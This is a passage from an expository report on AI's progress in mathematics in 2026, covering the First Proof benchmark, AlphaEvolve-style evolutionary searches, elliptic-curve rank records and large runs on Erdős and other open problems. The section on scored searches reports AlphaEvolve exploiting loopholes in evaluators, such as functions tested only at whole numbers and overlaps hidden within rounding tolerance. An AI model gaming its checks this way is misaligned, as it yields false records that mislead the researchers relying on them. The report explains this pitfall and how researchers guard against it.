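This calculation treats the scores as exact, but ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If we treat the problems as a random sample, seven correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 percent. The comparison between the two systems is also uncertain. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the systems were equally good, the four problems on which they differed would split at least this unevenly more than 60 percent of the time. Each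 system also had only one run, and a second might have given a different score.

Other harnesses show that extra computing doesn't always help. In June, the UCLA system spent 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. In October, MerLean used Astra as one of its models and solved three fewer problems than Astra alone. A harness's results depend on how it divides up the work and how well it recognizes a good proof. A harness that discards a correct argument, or polishes a wrong one, can do worse than a single call to the same model.

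Very long searches also fail on some problems. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the third batch. It used about 83 million tokens on a problem about geodesic boundaries, more than on any other problem, and did not solve it. That was also the only problem ProofCouncil failed to solve, although Astra had solved it in a single call.

### Why the batches don't form a trend

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, going from seven to nine and from five to seven. The systems had almost certainly improved, since both used newer models. But the increase can't measure by how much, because the two batches differ in several other ways:

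- The problems were new, and nobody has established that they were equally difficult.
- The limit on the human proofs rose from eight pages to twelve, which should have made the test harder.
- In June, a solution passed on the editors' verdict, while in October it needed an average correctness score of at least 0.5.
- In October, systems lost marks for wrong answers and could gain by leaving a problem blank.
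- ProofCouncil's June total of seven includes the problem it never answered.

Adding the batches together, for example to give OpenAI 12 correct answers out of 20, would mix two models, two sets of problems and two definitions of a correct answer, so the total would not be the yield of any actual system. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it has not been running long enough for meaningful extrapolation. The fall in costs is easier to interpret because costs don't depend on how answers are graded. OpenAI's fell from \$117 to \$36 for ten problems, and ProofCouncil's from about \$3,200 to \$1,888.

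Results that developers obtain on their own are even harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the UCLA entry, report that Ansatz passed all ten problems in the second batch, with nine full solutions and one partial one. A language model judged the solutions, rather than a panel of experts. The team ran Ansatz in September, three months after First Proof published the answers, but blocked its access to the web. Two problems needed a second session without the original time limit.

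The same team let the agents that wrote the arguments also review them, and the agents rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted ones and rejected 20. The team did not choose the 206 at random, so the overall error rate may differ, but the result shows why a self-reported "ten out of ten" can't be compared with six out of ten from expert reviewers.

### Other research-level tests

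First Proof is small partly because every batch needs dozens of experts and partly because suitable problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve a few in a year. Other tests avoid the need for expert review by using problems whose answers a program can check.

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. Each has a number or a formula as its answer, so a program can grade it instantly, which makes a large test practical. However, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a flawed argument and still be marked correct. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions, access that most of its competitors lack.

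Automatic grading also depends on a correct answer key, and keys can contain errors. A system that solves a problem correctly loses the mark if the key is wrong, so these errors matter more as systems get better. First Proof has an expert referee check each human solution before the test begins, and authors revised some of their solutions as a result. This is feasible for ten short proofs but becomes a large project for several hundred problems.

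IMProofBench, from the academic group behind ProofCouncil, is a compromise between the two designs. Models write full proofs of research-level statements and answer subquestions that a program can grade, but human experts still have to check each proof. The problems are private, so the group can reuse them to compare successive models. Outsiders can't inspect them, however, whereas First Proof publishes its problems, solutions and reviews after each round.

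Epoch AI now also tests AI systems on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 problems still open on the Erdős problems website in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of \$300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

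Astra solved 70 percent of the problems in First Proof and 3 percent of those in FrontierMath Erdős. The most obvious explanation for such a large gap is the choice of problems, although the budgets also differed and a proof in Lean requires additional work. Each First Proof problem had already been solved by a mathematician in at most 12 pages, usually within weeks or months. All previous attempts at the Erdős problems had failed, and some of these problems may have no short proof. The success rate on one kind of problem is therefore a very poor estimate of the success rate on the other.

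### What a short, known proof leaves out

First Proof gives good evidence about one task, proving a clearly stated result that has a short proof. Public systems can now do this for a large share of the problems that specialists meet in their own work, often for a few dollars. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most other claims about AI in mathematics, because the organizers fixed the problems in advance, reported the failures and had experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to the project, but the organizers don't pay themselves from that money, and anyone can read the reviews.

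Even within this task, the systems have information that researchers usually lack. Several of the problems begin with "Prove that", so the system can assume the statement is true, and the selection rules guarantee that a proof of a few pages exists. Someone working on an open question knows neither, and may spend months trying to prove something false. In other First Proof problems, the system must determine whether a statement holds or for which values it does. In June, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to two of these.

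The test covers only work that fits into 24 hours and a few pages. It can't show whether a system could sustain a project in which early results determine what to try next and the paper runs to a hundred pages. It also doesn't measure how well a system chooses problems. Abouzaid and colleagues note that finding suitable lemmas took significant effort, because someone had to recognize them as crucial steps in a larger work. The organizers have said they have no concrete proposals yet for testing whether AI can propose interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

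Problem 7 in the second batch shows how much this can leave out. Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain geometric object can always be shrunk to a point. He wrote beforehand that the definition of the object was the new part, and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition. The authors spent a few hours trying to prove that the object can always be shrunk, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found one, starting from the definition that Sarkar and two colleagues had invented.

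## Searches for mathematical examples that a program can score

Solving Sarkar's problem meant finding a counterexample. Many other problems involve finding an object with some desired property, such as a graph with many edges, a dense packing, an unusual curve or a fast algorithm. For some of these, a program can score each candidate, which is why such searches are at the top of the suitability table.

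### How the search works

Most AI systems for these problems run an evolutionary search:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores a candidate object, and a simple starting program that builds one.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. The evaluator runs each variation and scores the object it builds.
4. The system keeps the programs with the highest scores and returns to step 2.

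For a small example, take ten points and link as many pairs as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. The evaluator counts the links but gives zero to any graph with a forbidden loop. The starting program links each point to the next in a line, which makes nine links. Two rounds might go like this:

| Round | What the new program does | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Also links each point to the one two places along | 17 | 0 (triangles) |
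| 1 | Also links the last point to the first, making a ring | 10 | 10, kept |
| 2 | Also links opposite points of the ring | 15 | 0 (loops of four) |
| 2 | Goes through the remaining pairs in order and links each one that creates no forbidden loop | 13 | 13, kept |

A search that only adds links cannot improve on the 13-link graph, because any further link would create a forbidden loop. The maximum is 15 links, which the Petersen graph reaches with two groups of five points. The first group is linked in a ring, each point in the second is linked to the points two places away, and each point in the first is linked to its counterpart in the second. A program can build this graph in a few lines, so a model could rewrite any of the programs above to produce it in one step.

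Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use the same puzzle with 50 points to explain why AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches among programs rather than graphs. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links and can be generated by a short program. Most of the messy graphs on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no such program, so a search among programs can avoid many of them.

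A call to a language model costs far more than adding a link to a graph, so when candidates are quick to score, an ordinary search can test vastly more of them for the same money. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by having the model write programs that do the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may test millions of candidates. The most successful programs tend to be ones that search broadly early on and ones that make fine adjustments later.

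### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had built more specialized systems before this. Moradifam describes AlphaTensor, which treated the search for ways to multiply matrices as a game and found faster methods for some small matrices. FunSearch, published in 2023, replaced the game with a language model that writes code. It found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions in each direction. In four dimensions, it corresponds to a group of cards from the game Set that contains no valid set.

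FunSearch could vary only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve varies whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Unlike FunSearch, it also does better with stronger models.

Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. These results don't give a success rate for open problems, because some of the 67 already had optimal solutions. The team thinks experts could probably have made some of the improvements with traditional methods.

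The bigger advantage is scale, since a person needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. At three hours each, setting up all 67 problems would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

The computing can also be very cheap. One test problem is to find how low the peak of the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be, when both are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. A simple formula gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible. Earlier computer searches had lowered this to 1.50992, and Georgiev and colleagues beat that for a few dollars in model fees. Their most economical method was to run a cheap model many times. A stronger model needed about half as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate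 constructions.

AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the person instructing it was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, it had to find a small Nikodym set in a finite plane of *q*² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points of the plane. When the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out roughly that many. On an open problem, nobody would know that such a hint was true.

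AlphaEvolve can also look for a construction that works at every size. The researchers asked it for small Kakeya sets in finite grids with *p* positions per side, where *p* is prime. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of four. With *p* = 101, this is 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points in the grid. The first two terms match the previous record, so the set improves on it only in the small remainder.

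A claim about infinitely many primes needs a proof, which the scoring program can't supply. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote one, and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

Other groups have since released similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. General coding agents can now run a similar loop. *The Agentic Researcher* describes agents that plan experiments, run them and revise the plan, in one case for over 20 hours without human intervention. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, cites the public repository of AlphaEvolve's problems.

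### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at this point meets the curve again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000), and similar steps lead to infinitely many more. This curve has rank 1, because all its rational points come from a single starting point. A curve of rank 2 needs two starting points, and so on.

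Mathematicians have looked for curves of high rank for decades, and progress was slow until 2026.

| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell found both of their curves within a few days. They used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, but they already knew the field well.

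A program can easily check such a record. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, the entry for the rank-31 curve, lists 31 points. The program can put each point into the equation, using exact arithmetic, to confirm that it lies on the curve. It then computes a number called the regulator, which is zero if the points are not independent. Here the regulator is about 5.5 × 10³⁹, so a rounding error could hardly explain why it isn't zero. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) also lists 32 points for the newest curve.

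The points prove only that the rank is at least 32, since there could be another independent point that nobody has found. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, the rank is exactly 32 if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are both true.

Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* covered these records in November under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The AI-assisted searches took the record three steps further without a fundamentally new method. The column reported that they used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, and that the main question, whether ranks have an upper limit, is still open.

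Elkies's technique starts from a surface made up of infinitely many elliptic curves, nearly all of which have rank at least 17, and then searches this family for curves with additional independent points. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) reports that every curve of rank above 24 known before the summer of 2026 came from the same surface. The paper also reports that Claude's curves of rank 30 and 31 do not belong to Elkies's family, and that Alpöge and Howell had not yet revealed their method. Both accounts can be right if Claude applied the technique to a different family. Outsiders can confirm the record, but they can't tell how much of the search was new until the method is public.

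### How scored searches go wrong

An evolutionary search optimizes the evaluator's score, even where the evaluator is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in several set-ups. Some problems, for instance, require a function that is never negative, but a program can test only finitely many points. If it tests only whole numbers, the function x(x − 1) passes every test even though it equals −1/4 at x = 1/2. A search that tries millions of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones is likely to find such a gap, whereas a person writing down a candidate by hand would be unlikely to hit it by accident. AlphaEvolve also exploited evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

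Numerical error creates a similar problem. If an evaluator for packings ignores overlaps smaller than a billionth to allow for rounding, the search can overlap the disks by almost that amount and report a false record. Before publishing, researchers can recheck the winning object with exact arithmetic or with strict bounds on the rounding error. These checks are slower, but they are usually practical because only the winner needs them. The elliptic-curve records largely avoid the problem because their points have exact fractions as coordinates.

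A genuine record may still offer little insight. The programs that AlphaEvolve evolves to search for a single object are hard to interpret, and the object may be just a long list of numbers. Some objects do lead to new ideas. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analyzing them. The researchers simplified the approach by hand and found a better construction, which Tao developed into a separate paper. Other researchers used the new elliptic curves as the starting point for *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026), which studies how the rank grows when the coordinates may include certain square roots.

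Other records may get no such attention because there are so many of them. The rank-31 curve was number 302 on the leaderboard in August, and the rank-32 curve was number 4,239 in October. Most of the entries in between were presumably interesting for a reason other than their rank, or of little interest.

Some questions can't be settled by a finite search. A curve of rank 32 disproves the claim that no rank exceeds 31, but no finite list of curves can show that ranks grow without limit, and a failed search can't show that they stop. Theory is also needed to prove that infinitely many curves have at least a given rank. The K3 paper gives 19 as the highest rank for which this is known, and a single curve of rank 32 doesn't change that. In the problem about random numbers, each distribution gives an upper bound on the lowest possible peak, but proving that the peak can't be lower than 1.28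 required an argument that covers every distribution.

### How well the prediction holds up

Broadly, searches of this kind produced new mathematics before AI systems could prove open theorems on their own, as expected if ease of checking determines what AI can do first. FunSearch set its record in 2023, two years before language models became generally useful to mathematicians, by Tao's account. Ordinary computer searches had already been finding examples for decades because programs could check them easily.

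AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to an object raise its score a little, and it sometimes struggles otherwise. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The number of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching, so the researchers scored the distances between the cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful. This supports Wei's suggestion that a good check should rank solutions rather than just accept or reject them. Someone still has to design the score, and AlphaEvolve can't check whether it is a useful one.

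Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at problems that standard ideas can solve but where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination. They consider it probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That limit applies to this kind of search, not to AI in general. For example, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture used an infinite family of examples, which no evaluator could have scored one by one.

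## Large runs of AI models on open problems

OpenAI's model found that disproof in a different kind of run, in which a company gives a model open problems and examines the model's answers. Most of these problems have no program that can score an answer, and nobody knows in advance whether a short solution exists. Such runs have produced the best-known AI results in mathematics, but they are harder to interpret than First Proof because the company usually picks the problems and may announce only the successes.

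### What "open" means

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Weil's post has since disappeared.

The mistake was easy to make because the Erdős problems website calls a problem "open" when, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of that month. Erdős's questions and other people's answers were scattered over many papers, so some problems had been solved decades earlier and forgotten.

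Finding ten overlooked solutions is useful, but it is a different task from producing ten new proofs. Because an unknown share of the "open" problems on such a list already have solutions, even a correct proof from any later run may be a rediscovery.

### Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then marked open on the same website. It later published a much more careful account, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia's own checker, which assesses proofs written in ordinary language, rated 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the topics, quickly narrowed these to 27 serious candidates. Specialists then studied the 27 and asked outside experts whether the answers were new.

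| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Aletheia's own checker | 212 | 30% |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong, so the checker let through more than two wrong answers for each technically correct one. Another 50 were correct only under a reading that Erdős did not intend and that often made the problem trivial. Sometimes the website or Erdős's paper had left out a condition. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted an ambiguous term because the team had not given it the site's definitions.

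The remaining 13 answers correctly solved the problems as intended, but Aletheia had found five of them in the literature. It worked out three others by itself, but people later discovered that somebody else had solved them first. One of these, problem 397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized that they had solved an Erdős problem.

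Establishing which solutions were new took longer than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five after the final search. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts four. Feng and colleagues think that none of the five would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

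The run took a lot of human time for what it produced, with people grading about 15 answers for every one that was correct as intended and 40 for every apparently new one. In their survey of formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues warn against using 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions found in the existing literature and nobody has established that all 700 problems were open.

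Formal proofs would have removed the 137 wrong answers but not the other difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues set a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It proved or disproved nine (2.5 percent), which came from seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously settled. For the other three, the agent had settled a variant, some of the parts, or one of several readings of the question.

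### From one disproof to ten results

In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem, so obscurity does not explain the result. The conjecture was that the number of unit distances among *n* points is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), which is only slightly faster growth than *n* itself. The model refuted it with a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website and had criticized its use as a benchmark, counts the result among three that marked a turning point for AI in mathematical research. Bloom and three co-authors soon published related work showing that another famous conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers.

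On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results by an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection of results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In group theory, the model constructed the first group known not to be sofic, which means roughly that finite objects cannot approximate it. The ten also include results on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and on three Erdős problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

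OpenAI put the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly \$2,000, an average of about \$200 for each of the ten. The figure leaves out the time people spent on the manuscripts, the computing for the Lean proofs and, more importantly, the problems on which the model failed.

FrontierMath Erdős, on which GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures, gives some idea of how much failures add to the cost. The successful attempts cost \$218 and \$247, close to OpenAI's average in August. The other 66 used up their budgets without a result, so the expected cost of one solution was roughly \$10,000, about 40 times the cost of a successful attempt. The ratio for the August results could be much higher or lower, because the problems were different and OpenAI did not ask for the proofs in Lean from the start.

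The August announcement shows that a model can solve long-standing problems, but it doesn't show whether the model failed on 20 other problems or 2,000. It also doesn't show how much the model relied on other people's ideas, and researchers raised the possibility that some key ideas came from their unpublished work. Testing models on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget gives a success rate and a fair comparison between models. Even then, a solution may be only a small change to a known method, and experts may need a long time to decide whether it is.

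Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts at their list with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets.

| Conjectures | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Number 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

Ten of the 14 successes were on just two conjectures, whereas they would be spread over many if every attempt had the same chance of success. For this model, the choice of problem mattered far more than luck, and repeated attempts helped with only a few problems of intermediate difficulty. The attempts cost more than \$220,000 in total, or at least \$44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

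### The October 2026 release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). OpenAI says that almost every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). It also says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of its chatbot (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

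After choosing the problems and writing the prompts, people therefore had little left to do. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the shapes that polynomial equations define. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, and a person edited its write-up for readability.

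The zeta function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them exactly on the center line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that narrows further up the strip. In a 199-page paper, the model ruled out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, so the usual estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

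The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. It settled whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as selected by AI systems.

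Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two others relied on the first one's construction. OpenAI withdrew all three on October 7. By October 10, it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Liu later reported that OSVerify, an AI proof checker that Liu helped to develop, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts.

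Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) were withdrawn after somebody found a fatal error within days, but others may contain fatal errors that nobody has found yet. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could have problems. The manuscripts also depend on each other. For example, the proof about equations with solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

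### How high the yield was

Dividing 372 families by about 4,000 problems gives a yield of about 9 percent. Other reasonable ways of counting give 4 to 18 percent.

| What counts as a result | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Every manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| Every family | 372 | 9% |
| Families that OpenAI describes as full solutions | About 234 | 6% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

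Counting families can understate or overstate the number of problems solved. The Unique Games family, for example, contains a proof of the conjecture and separate, direct proofs about several optimization problems. If some of these were on the original list as separate problems, the count is too low. It can also be too high, because Leech and colleagues report that 27 percent of the families solve only special cases and another 10 percent are neither full solutions nor special cases. A family without a Lean proof may also turn out to be wrong.

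In the DeepMind run, Aletheia's technically correct answers also came to 9 percent of its problems. Only 0.7 percent remained after people checked what Erdős meant and whether somebody had already solved the problem. The October figure will probably fall by much less, since many of these problems are famous and specialists would have recognized an old solution. But experts have not yet examined most of the 372 families the way Feng and colleagues examined their 63 answers.

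The choice of problems creates the greatest uncertainty, because OpenAI has not published the list of 4,000. Suppose the model can solve 30 percent of moderately hard problems and 2.4 percent of very hard ones. A list with 1,000 of the first kind and 3,000 of the second would give 372 solutions. With the numbers reversed, the same model would solve 924, or 23 percent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. The difference may be due more to the problems than to the model.

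Lists that other people compiled can partly get around this. FrontierMath Erdős is one such list, and it predates the release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, gives the titles of the 37 families in combinatorics. Judging by these titles, at least seven of them settle conjectures on Bloom's list that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve:

- Any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences.
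- The van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of a single color, grow faster than exponentially.
- However one colors the whole numbers with finitely many colors, there are arbitrarily large sets whose sums and products all have the same color.
- The Ramsey number of a hypercube is at most a constant times its number of corners.
- Every graph splits into a number of cycles and single edges that is at most proportional to its number of points.
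- In three or more dimensions, *n* points determine about as many different distances as Erdős predicted.
- Five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ.

Seven out of 68 is 10 percent, close to the overall figure. This is a minimum for the list, because the model may have solved other problems on it outside combinatorics and OpenAI may not have tried them all. Likewise, the 90 results on the AI-ranked list amount to at least 18 percent of its 500 problems. Both figures suggest that OpenAI did not reach 9 percent by filling its list with obscure questions, but they rely on the company's own descriptions of what it solved.

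They also show how quickly a measured success rate goes out of date. Adamczewski and Bloom published a rate of 3 percent in September. By early October, the two models together had settled at least 12 of the 68 conjectures, or 18 percent, although the second model was not bound by the benchmark's conditions.

The computing was cheap, even counting the failures. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate \$100 to \$1,000 per result. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole run would have cost between \$400,000 and \$4 million, or about \$1,100 to \$11,000 per family. Failed attempts probably cost more, as they did on Bloom's list, because a model that finds a proof can stop early. Even \$11,000 is low, since an important open problem can occupy a mathematician for a year. These figures exclude the time experts spend checking the results.

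### Runs on a single famous problem

A company can also concentrate its computing on one problem, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI proved that this can happen if an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu notes that mathematicians expected this version to be much easier than the version without a force, which they care about more.

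Constantin reports that the model was the same one that produced the October manuscripts. This run was much larger, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours at a cost of millions of dollars. At the estimated prices above, each million dollars would have paid for roughly 90 to 900 families of October results, failures included. It is hard to say whether the extra computing was necessary, because nobody has reported how a single agent does on the same problem.

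On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, six weeks after OpenAI had proved that part of the critical strip contains no zeros. The number theorist Frank Calegari had said that nobody imagined proving OpenAI's result without also proving the full hypothesis. Alpöge's method extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger class of functions. On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid flow can break down even without an outside force. The proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the numerical part.

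Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had a part in several other results in Liu's history of the year:

| Date (2026) | Result found with Claude |
|---|---|
| July | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions |
| August | Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which nobody had one |
| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947 |
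| November | The Riemann hypothesis |
| November | Breakdown of a fluid flow without an outside force |

If everyone used Claude in the same way, one mathematician would be unlikely to get so many famous results with it. Alpöge may be unusually good at choosing problems and directing Claude, but also had early access to Anthropic's strongest models and presumably to a lot of computing. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed without giving other mathematicians the same access.

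We can't calculate a yield for results of this kind because we don't know how many famous problems people attacked in the same way and gave up on. The results do show what a skilled mathematician and a strong model can achieve together, but the October release is better evidence of what a model can do with one prompt.

### Which problems yielded

OpenAI's release covers most areas of mathematics. Theoretical computer science and combinatorics, which studies finite structures such as graphs, account for 77 of the 372 families, or 21 percent. The model wasn't necessarily better at these two fields, since they may have made up a fifth or more of the 4,000 problems.

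Mathematicians' own papers show a stronger concentration. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March 1 and August 20. They looked for papers that disclosed an AI contribution to the mathematics itself, such as constructing part of a proof.

| Field | Papers with a disclosed mathematical contribution from AI |
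|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 6.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 1.9% |

Combinatorics also had by far the most named open problems. Its questions are often short and need few definitions. Collections such as Erdős's provide hundreds of them, so it is easy to try a model on many. But the percentages measure use rather than success. Jin and colleagues add that fields may differ in how willing people are to try AI and to admit using it.

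The same study found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers with such contributions, and the papers describe 510 of them, or 71 percent, as fully resolved. This percentage is not a yield either, because mathematicians seldom write a paper about a conjecture on which their model failed, so the count omits most failures.

Among the 510 resolved problems, the conjecture was true in 329 cases and false in 181. In OpenAI's release, only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples. If AI could only search for examples that a program can check, we would expect most results to be counterexamples. Models now succeed at tasks much harder than those in the easiest row of the suitability table, and most of their results on open problems are general proofs.

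Some disproofs require more than a single counterexample. Erdős's first problem, from 1931, asks how small the largest number in a set of *n* positive integers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Powers of two have this property. For example, every selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could be smaller than in the powers of two by at most a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing an infinite sequence of sets whose improvement over the powers of two eventually exceeds any constant factor.

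Some well-known problems remain open, including the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions, the case that matters most to experts. OpenAI's release settles only a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The combinatorics titles do not include the sunflower conjecture or the Erdős–Hajnal conjecture, both on Bloom's list, but without OpenAI's full list of 4,000 problems, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model failed on them or never tried. More than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems presumably produced nothing that OpenAI thought worth releasing. Publishing them would let others calculate yields by field and difficulty, and would show mathematicians where a few hours of computing are probably not enough.

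## Machine-checked proofs: how fast they are produced and what people must still check

Many results from these large runs came with proofs in Lean. Until 2026, few new theorems had such a proof because people took so long to write one. AI agents can now write them in days, but people still have to work out what the code proves and make it useful to others, which takes longer.

### From years to days

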